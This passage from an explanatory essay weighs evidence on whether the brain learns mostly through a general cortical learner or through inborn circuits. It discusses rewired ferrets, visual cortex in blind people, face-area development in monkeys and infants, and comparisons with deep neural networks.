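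The review's explanation is that evolution enlarges the brain's learning regions by adding copies of the same parts, much as developers enlarge a neural network by adding weights. The deeper regions handle tasks that each need their own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error might choke before it succeeded.

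Researchers have linked some inborn drives to particular groups of cells. In 2015 Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker used light to switch on certain neurons in mice that had drunk their fill, and the mice began to drink within seconds. Switching on a neighbouring group made thirsty mice stop drinking. Other experiments in rodents have found cells that drive itch and nausea. In a few patients, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or nearby regions has produced sudden shame or despair. So at least some of the hacks are identifiable sets of cells, and they affect what an animal wants as well as how it moves.

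### A general learner with inborn goals

Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone combine the general learner view with much of the million hacks view. Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, explains their position in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In their view, the cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions form a learning subsystem, which produces little of use at first and learns throughout life. The hypothalamus and the brainstem form most of a steering subsystem. Its circuits are mostly inborn, and they handle reflexes and send the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

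On this account, squirrels and people have similar cortices, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk because their steering subsystems reward different things. Marblestone had developed part of this idea earlier with Wayne and Kording. Their paper *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) proposed that the brain trains different regions with different measures of error, within a structure that evolution has laid out.

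The main difficulty is explaining how inborn circuits could reward anything a person has to learn about. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, but the genome can't contain a circuit that recognises scientists. It also can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent them.

Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this with a set of predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from activity in the learning regions. His best-developed example is laughter. He believes that a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the learning regions and strengthens its connections from those that tend to be active just before the laughter. As the child learns about more complicated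 situations, an awkward remark can activate some of the same neurons. The predictor then signals that laughter is due, and the hypothalamic circuit responds, even though it did not evolve to detect awkward remarks.

Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds to thousands of such predictors, each with a matching inborn signal. The genome could easily specify that many by the estimates above, and the number is close to the "thousands" of specialised subsystems in Singh's account of Minsky's theory.

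Some evidence from animals fits this picture. A young songbird remembers an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its neurons release dopamine, a chemical that many brains use as a training signal, according to whether a note comes closer to the remembered song. These error signals largely stop when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on both a learned memory and the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a small brain doesn't rely on a single reward. Marblestone still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

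He also cites the mouse atlases, because elaborate inborn circuits should need many types of cell, while a general learner should need few. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel had trouble seeing why each reward should require its own cell type. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, sympathised with Patel in an essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. He had long regarded cell types as a "mere 'implementation detail'", until conversations with Marblestone, Byrnes, Zador and others began to change his mind.

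One possible answer is that growing nerve fibres recognise their targets partly by the molecules on their surface. If two circuits have to do different things from birth, their neurons must connect differently before experience can guide them. They therefore need different surface molecules, and so different active genes. Neurons whose connections depend on experience can start out alike.

This makes the atlases good evidence about where the genome distinguishes most finely between cells. They are weaker evidence about the number of mechanisms, since one circuit may need several cell types and one type may serve in several circuits. Many of the brainstem types may also only regulate the body. Even a firm believer in the general learner view expects breathing and swallowing to be inborn, so a long list of such circuits wouldn't settle whether people also inherit mechanisms for reasoning or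 for judging other people. The review is also not independent support for Byrnes, because its idea of the two subsystems came from him and he helped with the writing.

In an earlier post, Byrnes argues that the cortex does things for reasons people can work out, because each of its calculations has to help with learning, prediction or choosing actions. Instincts may have no such explanation, because natural selection would have kept an inborn reaction that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. But he doesn't think a machine needs most human instincts to be intelligent. If he is right, a fairly simple learning method could reproduce most of the brain's intelligence even if the brain contains thousands of hacks.

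That depends on the cortex being a general learner, which is the less certain half of the theory. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) discussed one of the theory's foundations, the old hypothesis that the whole cortex repeats a single circuit. They found that neuroscientists still had no consensus on whether such a circuit exists, nearly forty years after some had assumed it did. One of the three later became one of the theory's main advocates.

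The atlases have since shown that different regions of the cortex use largely the same cell types, but similar cells can form different circuits. In the networks that Shuvaev and colleagues built, the units within a layer all work the same way, yet the networks could read digits from the start because the genome had set the weights. Ten molecules, each either present or absent in a cell, are enough to give 1,024 neurons unique labels, and such small differences could easily be missed in an atlas that groups cells by their overall gene activity. The cortex could therefore contain a good deal of inborn wiring that doesn't show up in the cell counts. A more direct test is to change the signals that a region of cortex receives early in life and see what it learns to do.

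## Rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of blind people

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region of the cortex does much the same thing with whatever signals reach it. In the 1950s he had found that neurons stacked above one another in the cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He came to see the cortex as many such columns, all with roughly the same circuit. On this account, the visual cortex handles vision only because its signals come from the eyes.

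*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the general learner view to this proposal. If the view is right, a region of cortex that receives unusual signals from early enough in life should learn to process them about as well as the region that normally does. If the genome instead gives each region a circuit for its own task, the region should process the new signals poorly, or treat them as the kind it evolved to handle.

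### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, which has separate parts for sight and hearing. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part for hearing, the auditory thalamus. One day after birth, the team destroyed one of the optic nerve's usual targets and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The team left its connections to the auditory cortex intact, so these now carried visual signals.

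Ferrets suit this experiment because they are born before the fibres from the thalamus have grown into the cortex. Gerald Schneider had pioneered the surgery in hamsters, according to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, and other researchers have used it to send visual signals to the pathway for touch.

The auditory cortex normally contains a map of pitch. Pitch rises along one direction of the cortical surface and stays the same along the other, because sound frequency has only one dimension. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that the rewired cortex contained a two-dimensional map of the visual field. The fibres from the thalamus still spread out widely and overlapped, so the cortex must have responded more to some of the signals available at each point than to others.

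A simple learning rule could do this. Under Hebb's rule, a connection becomes stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together:

Δw = η·x·y,

where Δw is the change in the connection's strength, x is the activity of the incoming fibre, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η sets the size of the step. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so fibres from neighbouring points tend to fire together and strengthen each other's connections to the same neuron. If the total strength of a neuron's connections is limited, fibres from distant points lose out. The neuron ends up responding to one small part of the view, although nothing in the rule mentions vision.

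Most neurons in the normal visual cortex also respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, and the patches for all the angles meet at points called pinwheels, like the blades of a toy windmill. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur looked for the same arrangement in rewired ferrets. They used 17 animals, six of them rewired, and imaged activity in the auditory cortex of four of the six while showing them moving stripes.

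The team compared 42 neurons in the rewired cortex with 48 in normal visual cortex and found no significant difference in how sharply they preferred one angle or how strongly they fired. But the rewired cortex's map of preferred angles was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The patches of neurons that preferred the same angle were also larger and less evenly spaced.

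The wiring inside the cortex had also changed. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres and labels the neurons that connect to the injection site. These neurons formed about 12 patches in normal visual cortex and about four in normal auditory cortex, mostly within one long band. The rewired auditory cortex also had about 12 patches, but they were larger than those in visual cortex. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, concludes that visual input changes these connections significantly, but within limits set by the auditory cortex.

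Some of the shortfall may come from the eye. Most of the rerouted fibres come from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply the normal visual cortex, and cells of this class generally carry a coarser picture. The two regions therefore learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the auditory cortex can do.

### What the ferrets saw

These recordings don't show whether a ferret could see with its auditory cortex or whether it experienced a flash of light as a noise. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had only one rewired hemisphere. They rewarded the animals for going to one side after a light and to the other side after a sound. During training, they showed the lights only in the part of the visual field that the normal hemisphere handles. Then they showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning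 is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that an animal that experienced this light as a sound would have gone to the side for sounds. The ferrets went to the side for lights.

They still did so after the team destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal. When the team then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting these lights but could still detect sounds.

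This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the auditory cortex has an inborn circuit that can only process sound. But Sur did not conclude that the cortex starts out blank. He told MIT News, in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" and that the effect of the environment "is not entirely independent of a basic genetic program".

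The auditory cortex may also have been able to handle some visual input before the rewiring. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons there respond to visual signals in normal ferrets. Sharma and colleagues detected no response to the stripes in two normal animals, but their imaging method averages over many neurons and could easily miss a few scattered ones that respond.

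### Specialisation before birth

Other researchers have transplanted brain tissue instead of rerouting signals. A piece of visual cortex from a rat embryo, moved into the region for touch, can form "barrels", clusters of neurons that each serve mainly one whisker. Sur reports that the tissue makes substantial connections with the touch pathway only if it is transplanted before the 16th day of gestation, about six days before birth. Timing also affects outgoing connections. Tissue moved from the back of the cortex to the front on day 12 can send fibres to the spinal cord, as the tissue around it does, but tissue moved on day 14 sends them where visual cortex normally would.

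The cortex is very flexible at first, but its regions begin to differ before the animal has seen anything. Several genes are active in only some regions before fibres arrive from the thalamus. The early flexibility is also weak evidence for general learning, because chemical signals from neighbouring cells could change how transplanted tissue develops without any learning.

Even the preference for edges at particular angles doesn't depend entirely on sight. Newborn monkeys already have it, and in cats and ferrets it appears to some degree by the time the eyes open. When researchers covered cats' eyes in turn, so that the two eyes never saw anything together, the cats still developed matching maps for both eyes. This apparently inborn specialisation needs electrical activity, which the developing visual system generates itself in waves that cross the retina before the eyes open. A learning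 procedure could therefore build some of the circuits before birth from signals that the genome arranges, much as a programmer might first train a neural network on artificial examples.

### Braille and language in the visual cortex

Blindness from birth or early childhood is a natural version of the ferret experiment. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activated the visual cortex of blind people. This included the primary visual cortex, which in sighted people is the first cortical region to receive signals from the eyes.

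A brain region can be active without contributing anything, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tried to disrupt the visual cortex of blind people as they read. They used magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the neurons beneath it. The readers made twice as many errors with the coil over the visual cortex as with the coil pointed into the air (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*). In later experiments, stimulation there also made it harder for blind people to work with the meanings of words. Brain scans have linked activity in their visual cortex to language, arithmetic and memory.

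The results for language would be the strongest evidence for a general learner. Reading Braille requires recognising small patterns in space, which a visual region might be able to do with signals from the fingers, but following a spoken sentence is a very different task. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has reported responses in blind people's visual cortex that depend on a sentence's grammar. In 2017 she proposed that the human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent", meaning its regions start out able to take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

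### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer reject this proposal. They say that a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and affects behaviour as a result. After reviewing the best-known studies, they conclude that no region meets this standard, even early in life. They argue that existing connections become stronger and the region keeps doing the kind of work it could already do.

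One of their simplest examples is the map of the fingers in the brain's touch region. Researchers often draw this map by labelling each spot with the finger that activates it most. Suppose a spot responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger. If an anaesthetic numbs the index finger and the researchers compare only the other four, they will label the spot "middle finger", although its response to that finger is still 6. Scans of people with a numbed index finger showed this kind of apparent takeover. When the researchers left the index finger out of their analysis of scans from before the injection, they got statistically the same map.

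A similar objection applies to a classic experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, the vast majority of neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the open eye. In a normal cat most of these neurons respond to both eyes, so the signals from the open eye were already there, although textbooks describe the result as the open eye taking over the other's territory.

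Makin and Krakauer argue that magnetic stimulation spreads beyond its target, so it can't show that the primary visual cortex itself contributes to reading in blind people. They also find it suspicious that stimulating the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the touch region for the reading hand. This would be less odd if the visual cortex helps with the words and not the dots, as the later stimulation experiments suggest. Makin and Krakauer also doubt that extra cortex explains why blind people often have a finer sense of touch. In one study, sighted people who practised a touch task for up to four days caught up with blind people.

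They argue that most of the activity for touch and sound lies outside the primary visual cortex, in regions that seem to handle several senses in everyone. Sighted people who learn to read Braille with their fingers activate the region that normally recognises printed words. Another region responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of moulds of hands in blind people. In a third study, sounds from different categories of object produced a pattern of activity in blind people much like the one pictures produce in sighted people. If a region's function came entirely from its input, there would be little reason to expect the same region to handle hands by both sight and touch.

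Makin and Krakauer also cite children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age 12. The children could see some things immediately and were susceptible to a visual illusion in which converging lines make equal bars look unequal. This would be surprising if their visual cortex had taken on other functions. However, some light may have passed through the cataracts and helped the circuits develop. Makin and Krakauer respond with a study of fish whose visual circuits formed without any activity, but fish don't have a mammalian kind of cortex, so the study is of limited help.

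The experiments on deaf cats are more informative, because researchers can switch off a small area of cortex by cooling it. In one study, three deaf cats located lights at the edge of their view and detected movement better than three hearing cats. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the first advantage, and cooling another auditory area removed the second. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference. In a second study, cooling a visual area abolished performance in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex could not replace that visual area.

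An area that normally locates sounds had therefore come to help locate lights. Makin and Krakauer take this to mean that the area always computed location and now received more of its information from the eyes. A defender of the general learner view could reply that the area's connections explain the result equally well, because an area that sends its output to the parts of the brain that turn the head may learn to locate things whatever its input is.

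The contrast with the ferrets somewhat supports this reply. The primary auditory cortex did not contribute to vision in deaf cats, but it did in rewired ferrets, after surgery supplied it with signals from the eyes. This suggests that a shortage of visual input was at least part of the reason it did not contribute in deaf cats.

### How much the two sides disagree

Makin and Krakauer accept most of the ferret results. Their main reservation is that the animals only had to detect a light, which doesn't require neurons that prefer edges at particular angles. Telling coarse stripes from fine ones is harder, but it doesn't require such neurons either. They also quote the explanation Sur's team preferred, that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality" (whichever sense it comes from).

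Makin and Krakauer deny that the auditory cortex acquired a new computation because they think it shared one with the visual cortex all along. For these areas, that is very nearly what Mountcastle proposed, and a believer in a single learning procedure would agree. The two sides use "computation" differently. In a neural network, the training procedure can stay the same while the network learns to do entirely different things.

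The fact that the brain only strengthens existing connections doesn't settle much either. Training an artificial neural network usually only changes the strength of existing connections, yet the same untrained network can learn to recognise digits or clothing. What a brain region can learn depends on the connections it starts with, and here Makin and Krakauer have a better case. Their examples suggest that early wiring steers each region towards certain tasks, even when the usual sense is missing.

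In 2024 Mengyu Tian, Bedny and colleagues published a study of that early wiring, which compared brain activity at rest in blind adults, sighted adults and several hundred newborns. They measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex matched activity in the regions for hearing and touch more closely than activity in the frontal regions involved in higher thought. In blind adults the reverse was true. The newborns' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults, while their primary visual cortex was between the blind and sighted patterns.

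Both sides can cite this result. The link to the frontal regions exists at birth, so blindness doesn't have to create it, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But sight apparently changes the newborn pattern a good deal, and that pattern isn't simply a weaker version of the sighted one. Activity at rest also shows only which regions are linked, not whether the visual cortex can process grammar.

### The argument under Cannell's essay

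The ferrets became well known among AI researchers partly through Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004), which used them as evidence that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm. Cannell relies on them heavily. He also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex. In the comments on his essay, he called the combined evidence "decisive" against evolved modules, at least in the cortex.

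A critic replied that none of these substitutes works as well as the original region. Cannell suggests in his essay that crude surgery may be to blame for the poorer performance, which is plausible but untested. The critic added that the original regions were still present, so the brain might be sending the signals on to them. Cannell answered that researchers had recorded directly from the rewired cortex. Tests in which von Melchner's team destroyed parts of the brain support him, since the ferrets needed their auditory cortex to detect the lights. These tests don't rule out that the auditory cortex passed its results to visual areas for interpretation.

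The critic then asked why a general learner doesn't just move a lost ability to another region after brain damage. Cannell said this happens all the time, but he overstated how well it works. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, because it can usually move to matching areas on the other side of the brain, which already do some language processing. Sur told Reuters in 2000 that other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

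The critic also pointed out that an artificial network specialises differently each time it is trained from new random weights, whereas the same regions of cortex do the same jobs in nearly everyone. Cannell attributed most of this regularity to where the nerves lead. That accounts well for the primary sensory areas, but less obviously for why language usually favours the left side of the brain, since the two sides have such similar connections. Someone who believes in general learning still has to assume an inborn difference between the sides, though a small one might be enough.

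Another commenter suggested that the experiments had only swapped one sense for another, and asked whether anyone had rewired cortex for a drastically different purpose, such as by sending sensory signals to the region that controls movement. Cannell could not remember a specific example. Makin and Krakauer raise the same doubt about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which has a different structure from the primary sensory areas. If it learned to see as well as the ferrets' auditory cortex did, that would be far better evidence for one general procedure. For now, the closest thing to such a test is language in the visual cortex of blind people. Makin and Krakauer discuss it only briefly, and say the experiments are too confounded to be decisive.

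## Are the brain's face areas inborn or learned?

Face recognition is the most familiar example of a special-purpose mechanism, and Tooby and Cosmides included it in their list of evolved programs. Faces all have the same parts in the same arrangement, yet most people can tell thousands of them apart. A few small regions of the brain seem to do much of this recognition. If Mountcastle was right that the cortex is much the same everywhere, these regions must have learned their speciality.

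### A region that responds to faces

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned the brains of 15 people as they looked at photographs. In 12 of them, a small area on the underside of the brain responded much more strongly to faces than to everyday objects. It also responded more strongly to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, so it wasn't responding to just any body part or any set of similar-looking things. The team named it the fusiform face area after the ridge it lies on, the fusiform gyrus. Later studies found it in nearly everyone.

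In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the visual cortex of 24 patients. Small patches in and near the fusiform gyrus gave a distinctive electrical response to faces but not to cars, butterflies or scrambled faces. When the team stimulated these patches, the patients often briefly could not name familiar faces. The exact location of the patches varied from patient to patient.

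Damage to this part of the brain can cause prosopagnosia, a lasting inability to recognise faces. Someone with this condition may not know their own spouse until the spouse speaks, but can still recognise most objects. After a head injury in a car accident, a patient known as C.K. had the opposite problem and could no longer recognise most objects by sight, but still recognised faces normally. If faces were simply harder to recognise than objects, C.K. should have had trouble with faces too, so the two abilities must depend on at least partly separate machinery.

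Some researchers doubt that this machinery is only for faces. In 2000 Isabel Gauthier and colleagues reported that the face area responds more to birds in birdwatchers and more to cars in car enthusiasts. She suggested that it distinguishes members of any category a person knows very well, and that faces are the one category in which everyone is an expert. But even in these experts, the area responds more to faces than to birds or cars. After developing prosopagnosia, another patient, W.J., took up farming and learned to recognise his sheep individually, although he still couldn't recognise people. He had apparently lost something more specific than visual expertise.

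Recent modelling also supports a special role for the face area. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) fitted a separate neural network to the recorded responses of each of several visual regions. The network fitted to the face area was the best at identifying faces, although it was trained only on brain data.

### Why a shared location doesn't settle the matter

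All this evidence comes from adults, who have been looking at faces for decades. The best argument for an inborn mechanism has been that the face area appears in the same place in nearly everyone. But most people who can read also have a region that responds to written words, in much the same place on the left side of the brain. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection cannot have produced a mechanism for reading.

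In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) also make this argument about buildings and tools. They add that monkeys trained intensively on symbols from an early age develop a region for symbols. They reason that something inborn must determine where such regions form, but that it can't be a template for each category.

They think it is a map of the retina. Some parts of the visual cortex handle the centre of the view and others the edges. People and monkeys look straight at a face, so its image usually falls on the centre, while a landscape or a building extends to the edges. If each part of the cortex specialises in whatever it receives most often, face regions will form in the central part and scene regions in the outer part. Everyone with the same map and viewing habits will end up with the same arrangement. The team had already found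 such a map in newborn monkeys.

Twin studies don't settle the question either. In 2010 Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues gave twins a test of memory for faces. Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, so genes account for much of the variation between people. But all the twins had grown up seeing faces. The genes might affect how much a child looks at faces or how well the cortex learns from them, and neither would require an inherited face mechanism.

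### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

The most direct test is to raise an animal that never sees a face. Yoichi Sugita separated ten Japanese macaques from their mothers within hours of birth, and their caregivers wore featureless masks for 6, 12 or 24 months. In 2008 he reported that these monkeys looked longer at pictures of faces than at pictures of objects before they had seen any real faces. They also seemed to tell similar faces apart, since they looked longer at a new face after repeatedly seeing another. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards, the monkeys easily told apart faces of the species they had seen, but had lasting difficulty with faces of the other species.

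Arcaro and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques whose caregivers wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered dummies and daily play with people, and could hear and smell other monkeys from behind a curtain. The team compared them with four monkeys that had grown up among other monkeys. By 200 days old, the ordinary monkeys all had four or five regions that responded more to faces than to objects. In the face-deprived monkeys, brain scans showed weak, inconsistent or no face regions.

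The rest of their visual cortex looked normal. The map of the retina and the regions for bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places, but the regions for hands were larger than usual, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202. These monkeys had seen plenty of hands, both their own and their caregivers'.

| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys raised without faces | 10 | 3 |
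| Time without faces | 6, 12 or 24 months | about a year |
| Brain scans | none | face regions weak or missing, others normal |
| Looking behaviour | longer at faces than at objects | longer at hands than at faces |
| Telling faces apart | apparently yes | not tested |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sugita measured behaviour, and an animal may be able to tell faces apart using general vision, without a brain region that responds most strongly to faces. In the monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues scanned, the relevant part of the cortex did respond to faces, but less than to hands or objects. The scans could also have missed a few scattered cells that respond most strongly to faces.

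The real disagreement is about where the monkeys looked. Arcaro and colleagues tracked the monkeys' eyes and analysed the 19 pictures that showed both faces and hands clearly. All four ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived ones looked more at the hands. The team concluded that monkeys have to learn to look at faces. They also pointed out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked longer at faces only on average, and that the difference was not statistically significant. The deprived monkeys' result for telling faces apart was not significant either, though both results were significant in his ordinary monkeys.

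This weakens Sugita's evidence, but a non-significant result from ten animals doesn't show that they had no preference. The eye-tracking result is also less decisive than it sounds, because the monkeys' strong learned interest in hands could easily have hidden a mild inborn preference for faces. The team didn't show the monkeys pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, so it could also have missed a preference that fades in the first weeks without exposure to faces. *Face processing in animal models* accepts Sugita's interpretation. It also cites a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces as evidence of a rough inborn representation that experience then refines.

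The deprived monkeys could have been born with face regions and lost them through disuse, but ordinary monkeys do not seem to be born with them either. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants, two of which the researchers scanned repeatedly from the age of ten days. Their face regions emerged gradually over about the first six months. At one month, the future face regions responded more to faces than to scenes, but they responded just as strongly to objects as to faces. Arcaro and colleagues argue that an inborn preference that needs experience with faces to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one.

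*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys began to see faces. Either the cortex can fully develop such regions only early in life, or the monkeys had formed different habits of looking. Some human evidence fits the first explanation. In 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues tested 14 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes, who could not see properly until they were treated at two to six months old. At least nine years later, they still had trouble noticing changes in the spacing of a face's features, although they had seen faces every day since treatment.

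### Face responses in human infants

Researchers can't raise children without letting them see faces, but they can scan infants who have seen them for only a few months. Scanning infants is difficult because they move, lose interest and can't follow instructions. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* tested six infants and found no region that responded more to faces than to objects.

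Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, tried again with better equipment and far more infants. They recruited 87, got usable data from 52, and based their main results on 26 scanned with a new head coil. For each infant, they used part of the data to find the points in the usual location of the face area that responded most to faces compared with objects. They then tested those points on the rest of the data, so that they would not mistake a chance fluctuation for a face region. The points responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. The same analysis of data from an older coil showed no such preference, which probably explains the earlier failure.

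The study weakens the claim that face regions take many years to develop. It also weakens the idea that the infant face area responds to faces only because they have curved shapes and coarse detail. The area responded more to faces than to the videos of objects or the swirling patterns shown between videos, even though those had more curves and coarse detail.

But the infants were between two and nine months old. A baby who sees faces for two hours a day has had 120 hours of practice by two months, and a neural network can learn a good deal from that much video. An inborn face area should also be easiest to find in the youngest infants, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while infants watched a rapid stream of pictures in which faces appeared 0.857 times a second. Brain activity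 at that rhythm would mean that the infant's brain distinguished faces from the other pictures. Face responses emerged only after four months of age. However, scalp electrodes pick up only a blurred version of activity in the cortex, so they could miss a small face region.

By contrast, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* found no effect of age on face responses in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that in adults responds to socially important things. If that region already responds to faces while the visual face areas are still developing, it might help train them.

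Some regions also specialise before a child can use them as an adult does. In adults, the regions that respond to scenes help with navigation. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) found that these regions already respond more strongly to scenes at two to nine months, before infants can move around on their own. The infants cannot have learned this response by navigating, though they could have learned it by looking around while people carried them. Some of the data came from Kosakowski and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

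### Faces by touch and sound

In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues tested whether people need to see faces to develop a face area, by comparing 15 sighted people with 15 who had been blind from birth. According to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, the volunteers lay in a scanner and felt 3D-printed models of faces and other objects on a rotating turntable. Touching faces produced a similar pattern of brain activity in both groups. Kanwisher told MIT News that "visual input is not necessary to develop this particular patch", though she thought seeing probably plays a role in sighted people.

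This result is a serious problem for the idea that a map of the retina fully explains where the face area forms, because the blind volunteers had never had a centre of view. But they could touch their own and other people's faces, so the result doesn't show that the face area develops without any experience.

Later work suggests that the area is less specialised in blind people. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language* (2023) compared 11 people blind from birth with 15 sighted people. In the blind group, the points that responded to touching faces also responded to Braille and spoken words. In the sighted group, the points that responded to faces did not respond more to words than to meaningless controls. The blind group's face responses were mainly on the left side of the brain, which usually handles language, whereas sighted people's face responses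 are usually stronger on the right.

Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, used a device that turns pictures into sounds. People blind from an early age learned to distinguish simple drawings of faces from houses and other shapes by ear, and the face sounds activated the face area, again on the left. So something like a face area develops in about the usual place without sight, but it may share that place with language.

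### Networks that separate faces from objects

Researchers know exactly what an artificial neural network starts with, so they can use one for a test that nobody could do on people. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether a general training procedure would produce separate machinery for faces. They trained one network to recognise people by their faces, one to recognise objects and one to do both. The networks trained on one task did poorly at the other, so the features that distinguish a chair from a cup apparently don't help much in distinguishing two people.

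In the network trained on both, every unit was available for either task. The team switched off groups of units and ranked the units by how much worse the network became at faces and at objects without them. They then switched off the units that mattered most for faces and tested both tasks, and did the same with the units that mattered most for objects. If the network had used the same units for both tasks, either change would have damaged both abilities.

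Losing the face units in the later layers mainly made the network worse at recognizing faces, as in prosopagnosia, while losing the object units there mainly made it worse at recognizing objects, as in C.K.'s case. The early layers served both tasks. Kanwisher says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network."

The patients are therefore no evidence either way on whether face recognition is inborn, because training alone can produce the same pattern of loss. But the researchers gave the network a correct label for every training picture, which an infant doesn't get. The labels named each person but gave only the general category of each object, so the researchers had decided in advance that individual faces matter. In a child, an inborn interest in people might make individual faces matter.

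Training on both tasks may also explain why people tend to see faces in clouds and electrical sockets. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared networks trained on different combinations of tasks with recordings of human brain activity. The networks that had learned to categorise objects represented images of such face-like objects more as people do. The tendency could therefore be a side effect of learning to recognise both faces and objects, though it looks like the work of an inborn face detector that produces false alarms but rarely misses a face.

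Other experiments found units that prefer faces in networks never trained on faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest. The network still developed units that preferred faces and showed no significant loss in distinguishing faces, although the units were less specific to faces than usual. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found face-selective units in an untrained version of AlexNet with shuffled weights.

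Song and colleagues used pictures of faces and 15 other categories. The layer they examined has 43,264 units in the standard design. If each unit responded most strongly to a random category, about 2,700 would respond most strongly to faces. Real units are not that random, but the example shows why a few face-selective cells in a newborn brain would be weak evidence of an inherited face mechanism. A large cluster of them in the same place in every newborn would be much better evidence.

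### What the genome might supply instead

Most researchers now look for something that could steer learning towards faces but is simpler than an inborn face recogniser. One candidate is an inborn bias in attention. In 1991 Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues reported that newborns less than an hour old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with scrambled features. Morton and Johnson proposed that a circuit beneath the cortex makes infants look at anything roughly face-like, and that the cortex learns from what they then see.

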